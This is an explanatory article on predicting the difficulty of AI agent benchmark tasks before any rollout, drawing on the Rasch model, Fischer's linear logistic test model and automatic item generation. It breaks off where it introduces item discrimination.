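# Predicting the difficulty of agentic tasks before any model attempts them

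## What difficulty means and what can be known in advance

An agentic task is one that an AI system carries out over many steps using tools such as a file editor, a command line or a web browser. The system, called an agent, consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its instructions, runs the tools it calls and returns the results. Researchers measure what agents can do by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for grading each attempt. The tasks range from ones that nearly every agent fails to ones that every agent completes. Predicting a task's difficulty before any agent attempts it is a new problem in AI research, but educational testing has long dealt with a similar one, because examiners want to know how hard a question is before they put it in an exam. Much of the vocabulary comes from that field.

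In one example of an agentic task, an agent had to fix a function in a code library that returned file paths with backslashes instead of the forward slashes its documentation promised. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one attempt, which took 45 steps. By step 20 the agent had written a script that reproduced the bug. At step 23 it fixed the bug by changing one line of source code, and it spent the remaining steps testing. A complete attempt like this is called a rollout.

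### The price of finding out by running

Every step of a rollout needs at least one paid call to the language model. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 rollouts, covering nine models and nine benchmarks. That is under two dollars a rollout, but a reliable figure needs repeated rollouts because the same agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that running everything eight times would have raised the bill to roughly $320,000. A single benchmark can also take weeks if the rollouts run one after another.

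Running fewer tasks saves money. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, kept only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier attempts had solved, which cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and still ranked the agents in nearly the same order. Tasks of middling difficulty separate strong agents from weak ones better than tasks that every agent passes. But the filter needs pass rates from earlier rollouts, which the designer of a draft benchmark doesn't have.

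A forecast based on a task's text could estimate its difficulty using far fewer tokens (words or pieces of words) than running a model on the task. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) compare the two approaches for a benchmark of 100 tasks. Ten rollouts per task, at 100,000 tokens each, use about 100 million input tokens, while extracting the features for their forecast uses about 4 million. Judging whether the forecast is accurate requires a definition of the difficulty it should match.

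### The Rasch model

The share of attempts that fail is the obvious measure of difficulty, and it misleads as soon as different agents attempt different tasks. If half of the strong agents solve one task and half of the weak agents solve another, the two tasks have the same pass rate, but the one that stopped the strong agents is harder. The Rasch model, which Georg Rasch published in 1960 for tests of intelligence and attainment, deals with this by estimating solvers and items together. (An item is one question or task in a test.) Each solver has an ability θ and each item a difficulty b, both on one scale, and the chance of success p depends only on the difference between them:

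p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The formula is easier to handle as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Dividing p by 1 − p leaves e^(θ − b), and taking the natural logarithm leaves

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b

The log-odds of success equal ability minus difficulty. When the two are equal, the log-odds are zero and the chance of success is 50%. Revelle's textbook chapter *The “New Psychometrics”* borrows a comparison with high jumping, where we can judge how good the jumpers are from the heights they clear, and how high the bars are from who clears them. Adding five to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, so the results don't determine where zero is on the scale. Researchers usually set the average ability to zero.

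*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) fitted this model to results on 250 security tasks. In each task, the agent receives a software repository with planted vulnerabilities and a description of the threats the software faces. It is not told what the weakness is, where it is or how many places it affects. In a file server, for instance, an attacker needs only one piece of code that lets a user read files outside the shared folder, but the agent must find and repair every such piece without disabling downloads. The agent has at most an hour, after which a program checks that the attacks no longer work and that the software still does.

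Each of eleven agents attempted every task four times. Their fitted abilities fall into three tiers, with four agents at the top (including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra), two in the middle and five at the bottom. The fitted model gives the chance that an agent of average ability in each tier succeeds on the task of median difficulty, and simple arithmetic gives the chance on a task one unit harder.

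| Tier | Chance on the median task | Odds | Log-odds | Log-odds one unit harder | Chance one unit harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 77% | 3.35 | 1.21 | 0.21 | 55% |
| Middle | 61% | 1.56 | 0.45 | −0.55 | 37% |
| Lower | 42% | 0.72 | −0.32 | −1.32 | 21% |

Raising a task's difficulty by one unit lowers every agent's log-odds of success by one, which divides the odds by about 2.7. The drop in percentage points is largest when the agent starts near a 50% chance and small at the extremes: an agent with a 99% chance would drop only to about 97%. The gap between the top and lower tiers stays at 1.53 log-odds on every task. This constant gap is an assumption of the model, and real agents can violate it.

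Because abilities and difficulties share a scale, one can also count the tasks whose difficulty exceeds an agent's ability. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues find 66 such tasks (95% interval 48 to 78) for the strongest agent, which has less than an even chance of solving each one. Each difficulty estimate uses 44 rollouts. At the average prices the paper lists for its eleven agents, 44 rollouts cost about $78, and estimating all 250 difficulties costs about $19,600.

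### What a fitted difficulty contains

A fitted difficulty is estimated from the successes and failures of particular solvers. The estimate is very stable if the solvers come from one population and there are enough of them. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) reports difficulties for 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions, fitted with a close relative of the Rasch model on two separate random groups of 500 language models. The two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.992.

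Task difficulties can change when the population of agents changes. Part of the change is harmless. If the average ability is set to zero by convention and all the agents improve by one unit, every difficulty falls by one unit and the order of the tasks stays the same. But the order can also change. *CurveShift* (2026) proposes a test for one such change, which adds a term to the Rasch model that applies only when a newer model attempts a hard item. If the term is above zero, newer models do better on hard items than their overall ability implies, and the gap between hard and easy items is narrower for them than for older models. Agents of the same generation also differ in which tasks they solve. In CWE-bench, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks at least once that GPT-6 Astra never solved, and GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Luck over four attempts explains some of this,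 but probably not all, since the best agent also varies by class of weakness. A single difficulty per task averages over these differences.

A task's solve rate also depends on factors that have little to do with the work itself. Krsteski and Meyer list feasibility, strict grading, familiarity and noise, and give two examples from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real repairs to open-source Python projects. Agents solved one task in 9% of attempts, and an OpenAI audit found that its prompt left out information they needed. They solved another in 72% of attempts, and the audit discussed it as a case of contamination, meaning that models had probably seen the solution in their training data. These figures don't show how hard either repair would have been with a complete prompt and a problem new to the models.

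Grading faults can likewise make a question look harder than it is. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a grader that accepts "4" but rejects "4.00", so a correct answer counts as a failure. The paper also used unusual response patterns to pick out the 50 most suspect questions in a benchmark, and manual checks confirmed flaws in up to 84% of them. Careless writing has a similar effect. In *BenchMarker* (2026), algebra questions with two or more writing flaws had an average difficulty of 0.24, against −0.25 for the rest. Contamination had a less consistent effect in that paper, where leaked questions were easier in a set of science questions but slightly harder in the algebra set.

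Fitted difficulty on CWE-bench has its own source of error. If a provider's safety filter refuses a security task, the attempt counts as a failure, which raises the task's fitted difficulty even though the code is no harder to repair. A forecaster who judges only the demands of the work cannot predict this increase. Some of the error in any forecast of fitted difficulty therefore comes from errors in the fitted values themselves.

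### What "before any attempt" can mean

Forecasts made before any agent has attempted a task can draw on very different amounts of knowledge. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two situations that are easy to confuse.

Suppose a designer has run agents on 200 tasks and then writes 50 more that no agent has tried. The designer already knows how difficulty varied with features of the first 200, such as the length of the description or the number of files to change, and how able each agent is at this kind of work. Predicting the difficulty of the new tasks only requires extending a known pattern to more tasks from the same source.

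If the designer has written all 250 tasks but run none of them, they have to use other benchmarks, with different authors and graders, to estimate both how features relate to difficulty and how capable the agents are. Ge and colleagues treat predictions made at this stage as a coarse first estimate, to refine once some results come in.

In either situation, it also matters which files the forecaster may read. A benchmark normally includes a reference solution (the correct answer or code change supplied by the task's author) and tests that decide whether an attempt passes. For the backslash bug, the reference solution might show the forecaster that the fix takes only a few characters, which the bug report alone may not reveal. In CWE-bench, the reference solution would reveal the number and location of the vulnerabilities, which the agent has to discover. Benchmark designers have these files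 and can fairly use them. But a forecast that relies on the solution may be accurate and still be useless to a company deciding whether to give an agent a new bug, because nobody has written the fix yet.

Shi and colleagues predict success or failure during a rollout, so their method can't be used before the agent starts. They stop the agent once the outcome looks clear, which saves 13% to 26% of the steps.

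### Scoring a forecast

Two measures recur in this literature. The first, AUC (the area under a curve from signal detection), scores predictions about single attempts. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. Suppose four attempts have predicted chances of 80%, 60%, 40% and 30%, and the ones at 80% and 40% succeed. Pairing each success with each failure gives four pairs. The success at 80% ranks above both failures, while the success at 40% ranks above the failure at 30% but below the one at 60%. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A forecaster can score well above 0.5 just by knowing which agents are strong, so a high AUC does not by itself show that it can tell hard tasks from easy ones.

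Rank correlation compares the order of the tasks by predicted difficulty with their order by fitted difficulty, without involving the agents. Spearman's version runs from −1 for a reversed order through 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. With n tasks and no ties, it equals 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Suppose four tasks run A, B, C, D from easiest to hardest, and a forecast wrongly moves C to the front, giving C, A, B, D. C is then two places out and A and B are each one place out, so S is 6 and this one misplaced task lowers the correlation from 1 to 1 − 36/60, or 0.4.

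Neither measure is very informative on tasks whose results were used to fit the model. The Rasch model estimates a separate difficulty for each task based on who solved it, so its predictions of those same results largely repeat them. On SWE-bench Verified, Ge and colleagues got an AUC of 0.945 from a model fitted to all the results, and 0.841 from their best forecast for tasks whose results they had withheld. The ordinary Rasch model cannot assign a difficulty to a new task. That difficulty has to be estimated from the task's features, as the linear logistic test model does by adding up the difficulties of an item's components.

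A fair test of a predictor withholds the results it is meant to forecast. In a test on held-out tasks, a researcher might divide a benchmark of 100 tasks into five groups of 20, fit the predictor on four groups, forecast the fifth, and repeat until every group has been forecast. The predictor is still fitted to results from other tasks in the same benchmark, which often have the same authors, style and grader as the tasks it forecasts.

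When a predictor is tested on a held-out benchmark, it has not been trained on any tasks from that benchmark. Krsteski and Meyer fit their predictor on sixteen benchmarks, forecast the seventeenth, and repeat this for each benchmark in turn. In one benchmark, long descriptions might go with hard tasks because big jobs take more explaining. A predictor fitted there would learn to treat length as a sign of difficulty, and it would pass a test on held-out tasks from the same benchmark. But on a benchmark where descriptions are long because they give hints, it would rank the easiest tasks as the hardest.

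## Fischer's calculus test and the linear logistic test model

In 1973 the Vienna psychologist Gerhard Fischer analysed a test of 29 differential calculus problems by listing the rules a student needs for each one. The test required eight rules in all: differentiating a polynomial, the product rule, the quotient rule, the rule for compound functions (one function inside another), and the derivatives of sin x, cos x, e^x and ln x. Baghaei and Kubinger (2015), in *Linear Logistic Test Modeling with R*, trace the idea to teaching. A teacher who knows how hard each rule is can see where students need more time. An examiner can use the same knowledge to predict the difficulty of a problem that nobody has attempted, as long as it combines only rules that earlier problems covered.

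### Adding up the operations

The Rasch model gives every item a difficulty of its own. Fischer's linear logistic test model, or LLTM, keeps the Rasch formula for the chance of success but builds the difficulty b of item i from the difficulties of its operations:

b_i = q_i1 η_1 + q_i2 η_2 + … + q_ip η_p + c

Here η_j (eta) is the difficulty of operation j, q_ij is the number of times item i requires that operation, and c is a constant that fixes the zero of the scale. The q values form a table, called the Q-matrix, with a row for each item and a column for each operation. Experts fill in the table from their understanding of the items before they look at any responses. Fitting the model to the responses then gives the η values.

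To illustrate the arithmetic with an invented example, suppose a short test uses four of Fischer's operations, with their difficulties given in the column headings, and c is −1.5. The last column gives the chance of success for a student of ability 0.5.

| Problem | Polynomial (0.3) | Quotient rule (0.6) | Compound function (1.1) | sin x (0.4) | Difficulty | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
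| 3x² + 5x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.2 | 85% |
| sin x | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.1 | 83% |
| (sin x) / x² | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | 67% |
| (x² + 1)⁵ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.1 | 65% |
| sin(x²) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 55% |

The examiner writes a sixth problem, sin(x³) / x², which needs all four operations. Its predicted difficulty is 0.3 + 0.6 + 1.1 + 0.4 − 1.5 = 0.9. The student's log-odds of success are 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, so the chance is 1 / (1 + e^0.4), or 40%.

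This problem contains both x² and x³, so a student has to differentiate a polynomial twice. Entering a 2 in the table instead of a 1 would raise the difficulty to 1.2 and lower the chance to 33%. Fischer first counted repetitions this way, but the operations that many items used more than once came out with negative difficulties, as if needing another rule made a problem easier. He concluded that students who had mastered a rule could apply it again without added difficulty. When he replaced all the counts with ones and zeros, he got positive difficulties for all eight operations. But counting repetitions worked in a university statistics exam that Klaus Kubinger analysed a few years later. Anyone who forecasts the difficulty of agentic tasks from the number of steps also has to decide whether to count repetitions. Renaming a variable in forty files takes many more steps than renaming it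 in one, but it may be hardly any harder.

### Estimating the difficulties and testing the table

Some tables don't determine the operation difficulties. If every item needs a certain operation, comparing items can't show how hard that operation is, because its difficulty can't be separated from the constant. A test made of separate blocks, each using a single operation found in no other block, has a similar problem, because adding the same amount to every operation's difficulty and subtracting it from the constant leaves every item's difficulty unchanged. Some items therefore have to combine operations.

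The number of operations can also be at most one less than the number of items. The invented table has five items and four operations, which is the maximum, so its sums could reproduce any five difficulties, and a perfect match would be no evidence that the table is right. Fischer's test has 29 items and eight operations, 20 fewer than the maximum, so his table could fail to match the difficulties.

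Fischer, in *The Linear Logistic Test Model*, estimates the operation difficulties by conditional maximum likelihood, a method that removes the students' abilities from the calculation. The simplest case has two problems. Take only the students who solved exactly one of (sin x) / x² and sin(x²). Under the Rasch model, the chance that a student in this group solved the first problem is

1 / (1 + e^(b₁ − b₂))

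The ability θ has cancelled out, so strong and weak students in this group should split in the same proportions. With difficulties of −0.2 and 0.3, 62% of them should have solved (sin x) / x². Both problems need the polynomial rule and the derivative of sin x. The only difference is that (sin x) / x² needs the quotient rule and the other problem needs the rule for compound functions, so the 62% measures how much harder the rule for compound functions is than the quotient rule. For a whole test, given each student's total score, the method finds the operation difficulties that make the observed patterns of right and wrong answers most probable.

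To check the table, researchers fit the ordinary Rasch model to the same responses. This model always fits at least as well because it estimates a separate difficulty for each item, so they test whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain. If the table is right, twice the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods (the logarithms of the probabilities they assign to the data) should follow a chi-squared distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of items minus the number of operations minus one. A value far above the degrees of freedom is evidence against the table.

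Baghaei and Kubinger carry out this likelihood-ratio test on 1,550 candidates' answers to 12 reading questions from an entrance exam for doctoral programmes at Tehran University. They assign four mental operations to the questions. The Rasch model passes its own check, so it is a sound baseline for the comparison. The test then rejects the linear logistic model, because twice the difference in log-likelihood is 1,108 and the threshold for significance at the 5% level is about 14. The correlation between the summed difficulties and the Rasch difficulties is 0.584, so the four operations account for 34% of the variance. That is no better than chance, since regressing 12 difficulties on four columns of random numbers would explain 4/11 of the variance on average, or 36%.

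### How closely the sums matched the items

The difficulties Fischer got by summing operations correlated at 0.87 with the Rasch difficulties, so they accounted for 76% of the variance. Eight random predictors would account for 29% on average with 29 items. The product rule and the derivative of e^x made no significant contribution. This is plausible for e^x, because the function is its own derivative and the student has nothing to work out. The result for the product rule is more surprising, though a problem can require a rule without being harder than others because of it.

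But the 0.87 correlation was calculated on the same 29 problems Fischer used to estimate the eight difficulties, so it doesn't measure how well they would predict the difficulty of a new problem. The usual correction for the number of predictors in a regression lowers the variance explained from 76% to 66%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.81. This correction doesn't account for Fischer changing the coding of the table after seeing results.

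Later applications that Baghaei and Kubinger review reached similar or higher figures. Zeuch, Holling and Kuhn studied Latin square puzzles in 2011. Each symbol may appear only once in every row and column of a grid, and the test-taker must work out which symbol belongs in a marked cell. The features were the number of processing steps and the number of rows and columns that the solver must consider at once (two, three or four). Considering four at once was the hardest operation, followed by considering three, an additional processing step, and considering two. The researchers had expected the additional step to matter least. The sums correlated at 0.85 with the fitted difficulties. This test is probably the nearest of them all to an agentic task, since it separates the length of the work from how much the solver has to keep in mind at any point.

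Chen, MacDonald and Leu obtained 0.95 in the same year, with six operations in a fractions test that 2,612 Taiwanese students took. The hardest operations were applying judgement and providing interpretations, and the easiest were computation and routine problems. The likelihood-ratio test still favoured the Rasch model, and they attributed this to the sample size.

Kubinger's first LLTM for a statistics exam used as its operations the decisions a student makes when choosing a statistical method, such as recognising a variable's measurement scale, checking whether the data are normally distributed and checking whether they come in pairs. The Rasch model fitted significantly better than this version. Kubinger then added each question's position in the booklet and the length of its text, and the LLTM fitted as well as the Rasch model. Philipp Sonnleitner got a similar result in 2008 with a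 German reading test. Eight properties, including the complexity of the text and the inferences it required, did not reproduce the difficulties until Sonnleitner added the number of answer options and the number of correct ones.

An examiner can record all of these additions in advance, so a forecast can use them. They also suggest that experts tend to leave out a task's format when they describe it. But both researchers found them by changing a model after it had failed on their data, and Baghaei and Kubinger say that such changes always need to be confirmed on an independent sample.

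Like the calculus result, the correlations for Latin squares and fractions and the eventual success with the statistics exam come from the same items used to fit the models, not from held-out ones. A model can also fit loosely even when its operations are statistically significant. Anderson, Sommerhoff and colleagues (2022) built elementary arithmetic problems from three features: the type of operation, whether the sum crosses ten, and the number of digits in the second term. All three were significant, but together they explained 20% of the variance in difficulty, a correlation of about 0.45.

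### Explanatory item response models

Wilson and De Boeck, in *Descriptive and explanatory item response models*, sort models into four types by whether they are descriptive or explanatory for items and for people. A model is descriptive for items if it only assigns each one a difficulty, and explanatory if it derives the difficulties from the items' features. The same distinction applies to people and their abilities. The LLTM is explanatory for items but descriptive for people, because it estimates one ability for each person without deriving it from features.

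They fit all four types to the answers of 316 people to 24 items about verbal aggression. Each item describes a frustrating situation and a reaction, such as a bus failing to stop and the respondent wanting to scold. An answer of "yes" or "perhaps" scores 1. No answer is right or wrong, so an item's difficulty is how reluctant people are to agree with it. The item features are whether the respondent would want to react or would actually do so, whether someone else is to blame, and whether the reaction is cursing, scolding or shouting. The person features are gender and a score for anger as a character trait. The table gives each model's deviance, which measures misfit, so lower is better.

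| | People described only | People explained by features |
|---|---|---|
| Items described only | 8,072 (Rasch model) | 8,060 |
| Items explained by features | 8,232 (LLTM) | 8,220 |

Adding the features of the people improves the fit by 12 in both rows. The gain is small because trait anger accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people, and gender accounts for almost none. In a study of agents, the corresponding features would describe the language model and the scaffold.

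The LLTM replaces the 24 free difficulties with four feature weights and a constant. This worsens the fit by 160, with 19 degrees of freedom, so by the usual standard Wilson and De Boeck have to reject the model. But its difficulties correlate at 0.94 with those of the Rasch model. For example, the LLTM difficulty of wanting to scold when the bus fails to stop is −0.70, the sum of 0.02 for scolding, 0 for wanting, −1.03 because someone else is to blame, and a constant of 0.31. The Rasch difficulty is −0.57. A person of average aggressiveness would therefore have a 67% chance of agreeing under the LLTM and a 64% chance under the Rasch model. Actually scolding instead of wanting to adds 0.67 to the LLTM difficulty and lowers the predicted chance to 51%.

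The LLTM fails the significance test because its equation has no error term. Two items with the same row in the table must have exactly the same difficulty, and with enough respondents even a trivial difference between them is enough to reject the model. The remedy is to add an error for each item:

b_i = q_i1 η_1 + … + q_ip η_p + c + ε_i

The errors ε_i have a mean of zero and a standard deviation σ that the researcher estimates along with the other parameters. The operations no longer have to explain the difficulties completely, and σ measures how much they leave unexplained.

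Leaving the error out also makes the weights look far more certain than they are. *EIRM Tutorial* fits both versions to a language test in which 318 learners repeated 30 sentences, with the number of embedded clauses as the only feature. Each embedded clause adds 0.86 to the difficulty without the error term, with a standard error of 0.05, and 1.00 with the error term, with a standard error of 0.34, seven times as large. The data contain 9,539 responses but only 30 sentences, and the precision of a general claim about embedded clauses depends on the number of sentences. Running more agents on the same 30 tasks would make the difficulty estimate for each task more precise but would add little information about which features make tasks hard. Embedded clauses alone predict difficulty poorly, with a leftover spread σ of 1.53 and a correlation with the Rasch difficulties of only 0.36. A version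 with finer scoring and two more features, the vocabulary and the number of grammatical function elements in the sentence, reached a correlation of 0.78 on the same 30 sentences.

If people have already responded to an item, the model can use their responses to estimate its error term, ε, and correct whatever the features got wrong. For a new item, the best guess for ε is zero, so the full error remains in the forecast. Yancey, Runge and colleagues (2024), in *BERT-IRT*, measured the effect of this on the Duolingo English Test. The items are words with their second half missing, which the test-taker completes from the surrounding passage. Their model predicts difficulty from 3,855 features. Most are embeddings (the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent text), and 15 are simpler properties such as how common the word is. Because the model has so many weights, its training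 penalises large ones, as ridge regression does in later work on agent tasks.

For words in the training data, the predicted share of correct answers correlated at 0.98 with the share among new test-takers. For words in passages the model had never seen, the correlation was 0.88. When the researchers withheld every form of a word, so that "work", "works" and "worked" were all new to the model, it fell to 0.76. The earlier LLTM correlations may well drop similarly on new items.

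### What the error does to a forecast

A correlation of 0.87 sounds like precision, and for a single task it isn't. Suppose the difficulties on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 1.5, and that a forecast reaches Fischer's 0.87 on new tasks. The standard deviation of the error is then

1.5 × √(1 − 0.87²) = 0.74

When a task's predicted difficulty equals the agent's ability, the forecast is a 50% chance of success. If the true difficulty is higher by one standard deviation of the prediction error, the chance is 1 / (1 + e^0.74), or 32%, and if it is lower by the same amount, the chance is 68%. Assuming normally distributed errors, about two-thirds of such tasks fall within that range, and 95% fall between 19% and 81%. The table repeats the calculation for other correlations.

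| Correlation | Standard deviation of the error | Range for two tasks in three | Range for 95% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no useful features) | 1.50 | 18% to 82% | 5% to 95% |
| 0.45 | 1.34 | 21% to 79% | 7% to 93% |
| 0.76 | 0.97 | 27% to 73% | 13% to 87% |
| 0.87 | 0.74 | 32% to 68% | 19% to 81% |
| 0.95 | 0.47 | 39% to 61% | 29% to 71% |

A correlation of 0.87 roughly halves the uncertainty of predicting with no features, while a correlation of 0.45 barely reduces it. The range is narrower near an extreme. With an error of 0.74, a task predicted at 90% would usually lie between 81% and 95%.

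The forecast can also be compared with rollouts by how much precision each adds. Precision is one divided by the variance, and precisions from independent sources add. Without features, the precision is 1 / 1.5², or 0.44. With the forecast, it is 1 / 0.74², or about 1.83. A single attempt by a solver of known ability adds p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success, and this product is at most 0.25. The forecast therefore provides as much information as (1.83 − 0.44) / 0.25, or between five and six, maximally informative attempts. That is a useful saving for tasks that are expensive to run, but it is a modest amount of evidence, and 20 or 30 actual rollouts by different agents would provide more.

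Yancey and colleagues use their forecasts this way, as a starting point that they then correct with responses. They piloted 1,039 new passages until each item had about 20 responses, a tenth of the usual number, and then added the passages to the live test with no significant loss of reliability or validity.

### Rejected models, wrong tables and interacting operations

Researchers who apply the strict LLTM usually end up rejecting it. *A Note on the Sampling Distribution of the Likelihood Ratio Test* (Alexandrowicz, 2009) examined whether the test rejects too often by simulating data for which the LLTM was exactly true, using 37 tables and 1,000 data sets for each table and sample size. At the 5% level, the test should wrongly reject 5% of such data sets, and it rejected between 3% and 7% for all but one of the tables. The exception had 12 columns, eight of which were near copies of the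 other four, and its rate was roughly 10%. So most rejections in practice reflect a real misfit, but they don't show how large it is. The aggression model misfits significantly but would forecast well enough for many purposes, while the model of the Tehran reading test misfits and is useless. Someone who wants a forecast should look at the standard deviation of the item error, preferably on held-out items.

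An error in the table is more dangerous, because it can leave the fit intact. If the expert in the invented calculus test forgets to mark sin(x²) as a compound function, the model can still match the five difficulties exactly, but only with different values for the operations. The derivative of sin x goes from 0.4 to 1.5, the polynomial rule from 0.3 to 1.4, and the quotient rule from 0.6 to −0.5. For a new problem such as x² / (x³ + 1), which needs only the polynomial and quotient rules, the correct table predicts a difficulty of −0.6 and the faulty one −1.7. The student of ability 0.5 would then have a 75% chance of solving it under the correct table and a 90% chance under the faulty one. Since both tables fit the first five problems exactly, the fit can't be used to tell which prediction is right.

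Such a mistake would usually also worsen the fit when there are more items than the minimum. *Identifiability of non linear logistic test models* (2000) suggests that mistakes in the table may explain much of the misfit researchers find. It describes a test that compares the table with a version in which some entries are free to vary.

The test in *Identifiability of non linear logistic test models* needs responses, though, so it cannot check a forecast for a benchmark that nobody has run. Frank Baker's simulations, which Baghaei and Kubinger summarise, showed that wrong entries distort the estimates most in sparse tables, where each item needs few operations. In a dense table, a few mistakes partly average out. Adding test-takers made little difference to the estimates. Baghaei and Kubinger recommend that several experts agree on the table before anyone uses it.

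Adding difficulties together is an assumption. Using the quotient rule and the rule for compound functions in one problem may be harder than their separate difficulties imply, because the student has to keep track of both. Wilson and De Boeck handle this with an extra column, the product of the two original columns, which is 1 only when an item needs both operations. If that combination added 0.8, the difficulty of sin(x³) / x² would be 1.7, and the student's chance of solving it would be 23% instead of 40%. But none of the five original problems combines these two rules, so their results can't be used to estimate the extra 0.8. Fischer's eight operations form 28 pairs, which would bring the total to 36 columns, and a test of 29 items can support at most 28 columns. A researcher therefore has to choose a few pairs on theoretical grounds or write many more items.

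Long tasks also fit poorly with the assumption that each step adds a fixed amount of difficulty. If every step must succeed, and each has an independent 95% chance, a one-step task has log-odds of success of 2.94. A ten-step task has a 60% chance of success, or log-odds of 0.40, and a twenty-step task has a 36% chance, or −0.58. The first nine additional steps lower the log-odds by 2.54 and the next ten by only 0.98, so no single weight per step fits both changes. Real agents can notice and repair their mistakes, which would change these probabilities.

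Kathy Green and Richard Smith also objected in 1987 that the LLTM assumes everyone solves an item with the same operations. A student who multiplies out (x² + 1)⁵ before differentiating doesn't need the rule for compound functions. Agents have at least as much freedom, since one may edit files by hand while another writes a script to do it. Green and Smith still thought the method was useful for items with few components.

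## Generating matrix puzzles and school mathematics to a planned difficulty

The linear logistic test model (LLTM) is usually applied to finished items. In item generation, a designer first chooses an item's features, then builds the item, and then measures how many people can solve it. This is a stronger test of a theory of difficulty than analyzing finished items, for the same reason that an experiment is better evidence than an observation. If the designer adds one rule to a puzzle, changes nothing else, and the puzzle becomes harder by the planned amount, there are few explanations other than the added rule.

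Test publishers are interested in generating items automatically because writing them by hand is expensive. *Using Automated Processes to Generate Test Items* (Gierl and Lai, 2013) cites an estimate of $1,500 to $2,500 per item. A 40-question exam that adapts to each candidate and runs twice a year needs at least 2,000 items, which would cost $3 million to $5 million at that rate. A computer can generate thousands of items from one template, but the publisher still has to test them on people unless it can predict their difficulty.

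### Radicals and incidentals

In 2002, the psychologist Sidney Irvine introduced the terms "radical" and "incidental" for properties of a generated item. A radical is a property that the designer expects to change the difficulty, and an incidental is a surface property that should not affect it. *Modeling Rule-Based Item Generation* (Geerlings, Glas and van der Linden, 2011) gives the example of a statistics question in which the need for Bayes' rule is a radical and the story around the numbers is an incidental.

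*Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models* (Loe, Sun and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that generates number series for people to continue. The series 1 2 3 4 has one pattern. The series 1 2 2 4 3 6 4 8 interleaves two, and the solver has to notice this before continuing either. Interleaving is one of the program's five radicals, all of which significantly predicted difficulty. The starting number is an incidental, so 31 32 33 34 should be as easy as 1 2 3 4. Loe and colleagues also let the arithmetic vary between addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, assuming this would have little effect on difficulty. Every incidental depends on a similar assumption, which can be wrong.

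A designer can also generate items without any theory of what makes them hard. *A Feasibility Study of On-the-Fly Item Generation in Adaptive Testing* (Bejar, Lawless and colleagues, 2003) did this for the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an American admissions test for postgraduate study. In one question, 1 centimetre on a map represents 30 kilometres, and the test-taker must decide whether two cities 2,000 kilometres apart are more or less than 60 centimetres apart on the map. The template can replace the metric units with inches and miles, the 30 with 60 or 90, and the 2,000 with 4,000. It then calculates a new comparison figure slightly below the true map distance, so "more" is always correct. The changes are meant to be incidental, so each new question is assigned the fitted difficulty of the original. Bejar and colleagues call this approach weak theory. Strong theory uses radicals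 to predict the difficulty of items that differ from any that people have tried, as a forecast for a new agentic task must also do.

### Embretson's matrix puzzles

Susan Embretson's cognitive design system is a procedure for developing a strong theory and generating items from it. *Measuring Human Intelligence with Artificial Intelligence* applies it to matrix puzzles, which are common in intelligence tests. The test-taker sees a grid of figures with one missing and chooses the figure that completes it. In one example, each cell contains an X inside another shape, and the puzzle has three rules: the X changes width along the rows, it changes boldness down the columns, and each of three outer shapes appears once in every row and column.

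The procedure starts with a theory of how people solve the items. Carpenter, Just and Shell had proposed one in 1990, based on a computer simulation, recordings of eye movements and experiments. According to them, a solver has to work out which parts of the figures correspond, and has to keep track of the rules already found while looking for the next. This gave Embretson two features:

- the number of rules
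- abstraction, which is present when the figures don't correspond directly, for instance because the solver must treat an empty space as a value

Their theory left out the work of seeing what the figures consist of, so Embretson added three perceptual features:

- overlay, where objects lie on top of one another
- fusion, where objects merge into a single figure
- distortion, where the shape of an object is altered

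The next step is to check the theory on existing items. Together the five features explained 79% of the variance in difficulty on Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a widely used test. When Embretson replaced the first two features with a measure of memory load, the figure rose to 81%. This measure adds up the levels of a puzzle's rules, because people try simple rules before complicated ones and have to remember what they have ruled out. In both versions the rules mattered much more than the perceptual features.

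Features tend to occur together in existing tests. In matrix tests, for example, the way the objects are displayed is correlated with the number of rules. Suppose that every puzzle with overlaid objects has at least three rules and every puzzle with separate objects has one or two. If the overlaid puzzles are harder, either the overlay or the extra rules could be responsible. A designer can solve this by crossing the features, or building puzzles with both displays at every number of rules. Comparing overlaid and separate puzzles with the same number of rules then measures the effect of the display alone.

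In 2002, Diehl and Embretson took eight puzzle structures, each of which fixes a puzzle's rules, and built each one in eight ways by combining four arrangements of the objects with fusion or no fusion. These perceptual features had a significant effect on the difficulty of the 64 puzzles, but it was minor compared with the effect of the rules.

Embretson had earlier generated 150 puzzles from 30 structures, using different objects for the five puzzles in each structure. The features predicted the difficulty of these puzzles nearly as well as that of the Raven puzzles, and also predicted how long people took. This is better evidence than the 79%, because Embretson had chosen the combinations of features before anyone saw the puzzles.

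### Predicting how sharply a puzzle separates solvers

The Rasch model assumes that one extra unit of ability raises the log-odds of success equally on every item. Real items differ in this respect. Embretson therefore uses a model with a second number for each item, the discrimination or slope a:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

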